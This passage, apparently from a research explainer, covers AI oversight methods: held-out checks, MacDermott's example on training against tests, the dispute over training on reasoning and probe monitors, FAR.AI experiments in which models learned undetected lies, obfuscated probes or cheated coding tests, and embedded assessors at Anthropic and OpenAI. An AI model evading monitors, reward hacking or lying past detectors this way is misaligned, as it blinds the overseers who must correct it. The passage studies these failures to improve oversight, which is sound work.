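Although their results differed, both experiments had a separate model read the AI's text and act on it, and both rewarded the AI based on what followed. The score in the shop measured what the customer wanted, while the score in the loan task favoured decisions based on nationality. Hindsight made the AI better at producing outcomes that scored well, but people wanted those outcomes only in the shop. Hindsight is the better choice when a bad outcome is easy to recognize, such as when a television turns out not to be 8K.

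The case for hindsight also depends on the assumption that the simulator's errors are unrelated to what the AI tells the user. That is reasonable in the shop, where the chatbot describes products but can't redesign them. The hospital's AI, however, designs the plan that the simulator assesses. It can't improve the simulated result through what it says, but training would still favour plans that the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. For example, a simulation of the first month might show a short shutdown and matching record counts, but end before the return of any patient whose allergy was missing from the records.

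On the other hand, a simulation that did include such a patient would show the manager something they had never thought to ask about, which their own forecasts could not. The hospital can get part of this benefit without giving up MONA's rule, which keeps the results of the AI's own steps out of its reward but doesn't stop the manager from learning from other sources. A manager who had read about allergy notes being lost at another hospital would forecast trouble for any step that left such notes behind.

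## Keeping some checks out of the loop

Developers need a way to tell whether a trained AI is any good, no matter how they rewarded it during training. If they use a test that the AI trained on, it may pass only because it learned to pass that test. A held-out check avoids this problem because developers don't use its results in training.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist secretly picks twenty patients with known drug allergies. After the manager approves a plan, staff make a trial copy of the records, and the pharmacist looks for those twenty allergies. If any are missing, the hospital throws the plan away and asks for another in a new conversation, without saying why. An AI that had the list of names could pass the check by copying only those twenty records by hand. But because the AI isn't told why its plan was rejected, the next one may have the same fault.

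### Discarding failures or training on the test

The researcher Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference with numbers in a 2025 example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells. In the example, developers have a long list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that really wants what its developers intend. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

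Suppose they pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If it fails, they discard it and start again with another random idea. Of every 100 models they train, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In general, Bayes' rule gives

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned),

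which here is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developers train between five and six on average before they get one.

They could instead make the test part of training and penalize the model for failing it. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training may then change the 81 failing misaligned models only enough to make them pass. If the one failing aligned model also learns to pass, all 100 pass and still only 10 are aligned.

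The 50% is proved from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about training, as MacDermott acknowledges. Training could plausibly find a small change that hides a fault before it finds a large one that removes it. But the penalty applies throughout training, and the similarity of two finished models doesn't determine how an unfinished model will develop. Early on, the same penalty might steer some models toward being aligned.

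MacDermott also compares the two approaches to looking for someone who speaks French. If you stopped people in the street and offered a million pounds to the first who could translate a certain sentence, you would probably find a French speaker. But if you put the sentence and the prize on a poster, the first person to walk past could look up the translation and claim the money.

### How far the example carries

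The calculation assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but people who read the same research and use similar data tend to have similar ideas. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each failure is nine times as likely if none of the ideas work, so the chance falls to 10% for a model that passes after one failure and about 1% for one that passes after two. Developers who keep going until a model passes will end up with an aligned one 10% of the time, the same as if they had no test. To avoid this, they would have to decide beforehand how many failures should make them stop.

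MacDermott accepts that discarding failures helps only if some ideas work and others don't, and that it does little when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds that the idea worked from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2%. Passing seven such tests, each doubling the odds independently, would raise the chance to 56%. But if the tests share a blind spot, as several IT managers might, the other six add little to the first.

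Discarding models is also expensive. A company that can afford only two training runs has about a one-in-three chance of getting a model that passes. If both fail, it will be tempted to release one anyway or to train on the test after all.

Developers usually choose their next idea by looking at what failed, as competitors do with a leaderboard. Test results therefore influence the model, but usually much less than training against the test would. A company might see a dozen results from complete training runs, whereas training against a test can involve running it thousands of times and adjusting the weights each time.

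A published reply to MacDermott argues that learning from failures is the best use of a good test. Developers can run the test on models they never intend to release, find out which training ideas are bad and drop them. A larger share of the models that reach the final test are then aligned.

The reply also objects to any general rule against training on tests. Training on a test usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. With MacDermott's numbers, training on the test is the better choice if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%, even if every misaligned model then passes. Some tests may be hard to fake early in training, when a model is weak and its values are still easy to shape, but easy to fake later. These tests are more useful for training the model early on than for checking it at the end. Training on other tests does harm from the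 start. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, a mostly honest model with minor faults earns less reward than a dishonest one that never confesses.

### The dispute over training on monitors

The most contested tests examine an AI's written reasoning or the activity inside its network, rather than its answers. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because penalizing bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

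In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers may train on an AI's final output, but never on how the AI reached it or on what they learn from their monitoring tools. His main evidence is OpenAI's experiment with penalties on written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends more mildly that, other things being equal, companies should prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

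Mowshowitz admits that his rule is hard to follow completely, because any use of a monitor's findings puts some pressure on later models. OpenAI's researchers likewise warned that if they fixed only the training tasks where the monitor caught cheating, the model might drift toward cheating that the monitor missed, though they had found no evidence of this.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs. He argues that RLHF solves some visible problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which leaves developers with the problems they are least able to notice. He would rather learn how a network represents concepts and write the intended goal into it directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* calls this consistent but probably intractable, and adds that an AI that keeps learning might overwrite that goal.

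Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks critics hold monitors to a stricter standard than other training signals. All training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, such as people's ratings of finished answers. Nanda thinks experiments should settle whether a model's reasoning or internal activity is a worse stand-in than those ratings. Internal activity might also reveal what answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that somebody was watching.

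Nanda's proposal for limiting the damage involves probes, small programs that read a property such as dishonesty from a network's activity. If developers train against a probe that stays fixed, they can probably fit a new probe to the finished model and use it as a check. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training, which might train the model better but could produce one that no such probe can read.

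Bronson Schoen answered that the real issue is whether any check remains. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and internal activity. If they train on internal activity and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper check left. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until somebody proves that it hides faults, which he considers the wrong way round. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read a network, and one kind of probe may still work after another fails.

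*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some monitors, perhaps many, while holding others back. It recommends holding back those whose mistakes are least related to the mistakes of the monitors used in training. It also suggests that when a monitor finds a problem, developers could respond more gently by working out which general principle the model broke and teaching it to reason from that principle, instead of penalizing each instance.

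Commenters objected to any suggestion that developers might do without a held-out check. The post's author replied that parents don't avoid teaching their children good behaviour just to keep a way of testing them. But parents also spend years watching their children in situations they never prepared them for, so they get a held-out check without planning one.

A lot depends on whether different monitors fail together, but few people have measured this. One suggested experiment is to train a model against one detection method, then measure how much worse the other methods become at catching the remaining bad behaviour.

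### Training with a lie detector

Experiments at FAR.AI have shown that the same kind of training can produce either honesty or evasion. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks the AI whether anything unusual has happened.

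In one study, researchers simulated reviewers who prefer a lie to the truth unless a lie detector catches it. They trained the detector, which reads a language model's internal activity, on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. The simulated reviewers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

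If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is less than 1 whenever d is above one third, so a model that lied indiscriminately would do better to tell the truth, even if the detector were fairly poor. A model that learns which lies go undetected can do better than that average.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and trains it towards the ones that score best. DPO trains the model only on the labelled pairs, so it never scores the model's own new answers. The table shows three of the resulting models.

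| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to the great majority of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. At 70%, an average lie would have earned −0.1 points, so the GRPO models had evidently found wording that the detector missed. DPO models lied only gradually more as the detector got worse, and their rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

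The strength of the KL penalty also affected how much the models lied. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models trained with a weak penalty mostly told undetected lies, and the lying fell toward zero as the penalty grew. Under the weakest penalty, the answers all followed one template that opened with a note of caution and a phrase about initial reports. The penalty's strength made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

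MacDermott's guess about training therefore holds only under some conditions. Training on an accurate detector produced mostly honest models, even though an undetected lie still received more reward than the truth. However, the original models had already learned to be honest, and the training penalized moving away from them. That penalty would not help if the original model were dishonest.

Many of the lies that evaded detection scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training with methods that explore less, keeping the model close to an honest original, and holding back an additional monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in labelling.

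The researchers tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one data set, and simulated all the reviewers. They doubt that companies could use such a strong KL penalty on the largest models. They count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts information in the conversation, so the hospital's two-line summary, which leaves out the allergy notes, would not count.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied coding tasks where models learn to cheat by copying the expected test results into their programs. When trained against deception probes, some models changed their internal activity so that the probes no longer responded. Others wrote justifications for the cheating. Combining a strong KL penalty with a strong penalty from the probes again produced honest models.

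### Outside assessors inside the companies

A company that keeps a check out of training has to resist training on it when a release is late, and notice if it leaks into training anyway. According to Redwood Research, one of the technical errors behind Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning went unnoticed for a long time. An outside organization could keep some checks where the developers can't train on them and watch for leaks.

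Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems undermine human control, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model may do harm inside the company months earlier, many risks depend on the company's own procedures, and a model may detect that it is being tested. The paper concludes that assessors need the same access as employees.

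Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access in October 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six can publish their conclusions and that the company cannot veto them.

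METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much more an assessor can see than the public. To estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the team spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

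Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic refused to supply it. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

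The private evidence affected METR's judgement of Anthropic's public claims. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

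A company can also adapt a risk report like this to its reviewer. METR (2025) read drafts of an earlier Anthropic report and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. After reviewing the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish changes the two had already discussed. The revised report may be sounder, or it may only answer the objections METR thought of. METR published two reviews and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). Readers can then see what Anthropic had concluded before it knew what METR would say.

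OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and sets out rules on the scope of their work, disputes and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. They will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work.

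Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce will share its findings with both OpenAI and the public.

Many safety researchers consider this access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers think the programme falls far short of that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't keep the promise.

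Wider access can weaken a held-out check, though. An assessor who examines only the final model can't affect its training, but one who also examines the training can. If they find that a reward encourages deception, the company should change it. But once developers have adjusted the model until the assessor's test stops finding deception, passing that test is weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that embedded assessors should examine training processes as well as finished models, so this problem will arise for them too.

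Assessors can limit the loss by telling a company what kind of fault they found while keeping the test cases private. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss some form of manipulation, OpenAI can write new tests for it, and Transluce can check the next model with cases that OpenAI has never seen. The hospital's pharmacist could likewise tell the AI to look for allergies in free-text notes without revealing which twenty patients the pharmacist will look up.

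Keeping a check out of training doesn't make the assessor independent of the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, work in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees, and would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. If companies choose their assessors and decide which to invite back, they may gradually keep the ones whose findings they find acceptable, even if no assessor ever softens a report.
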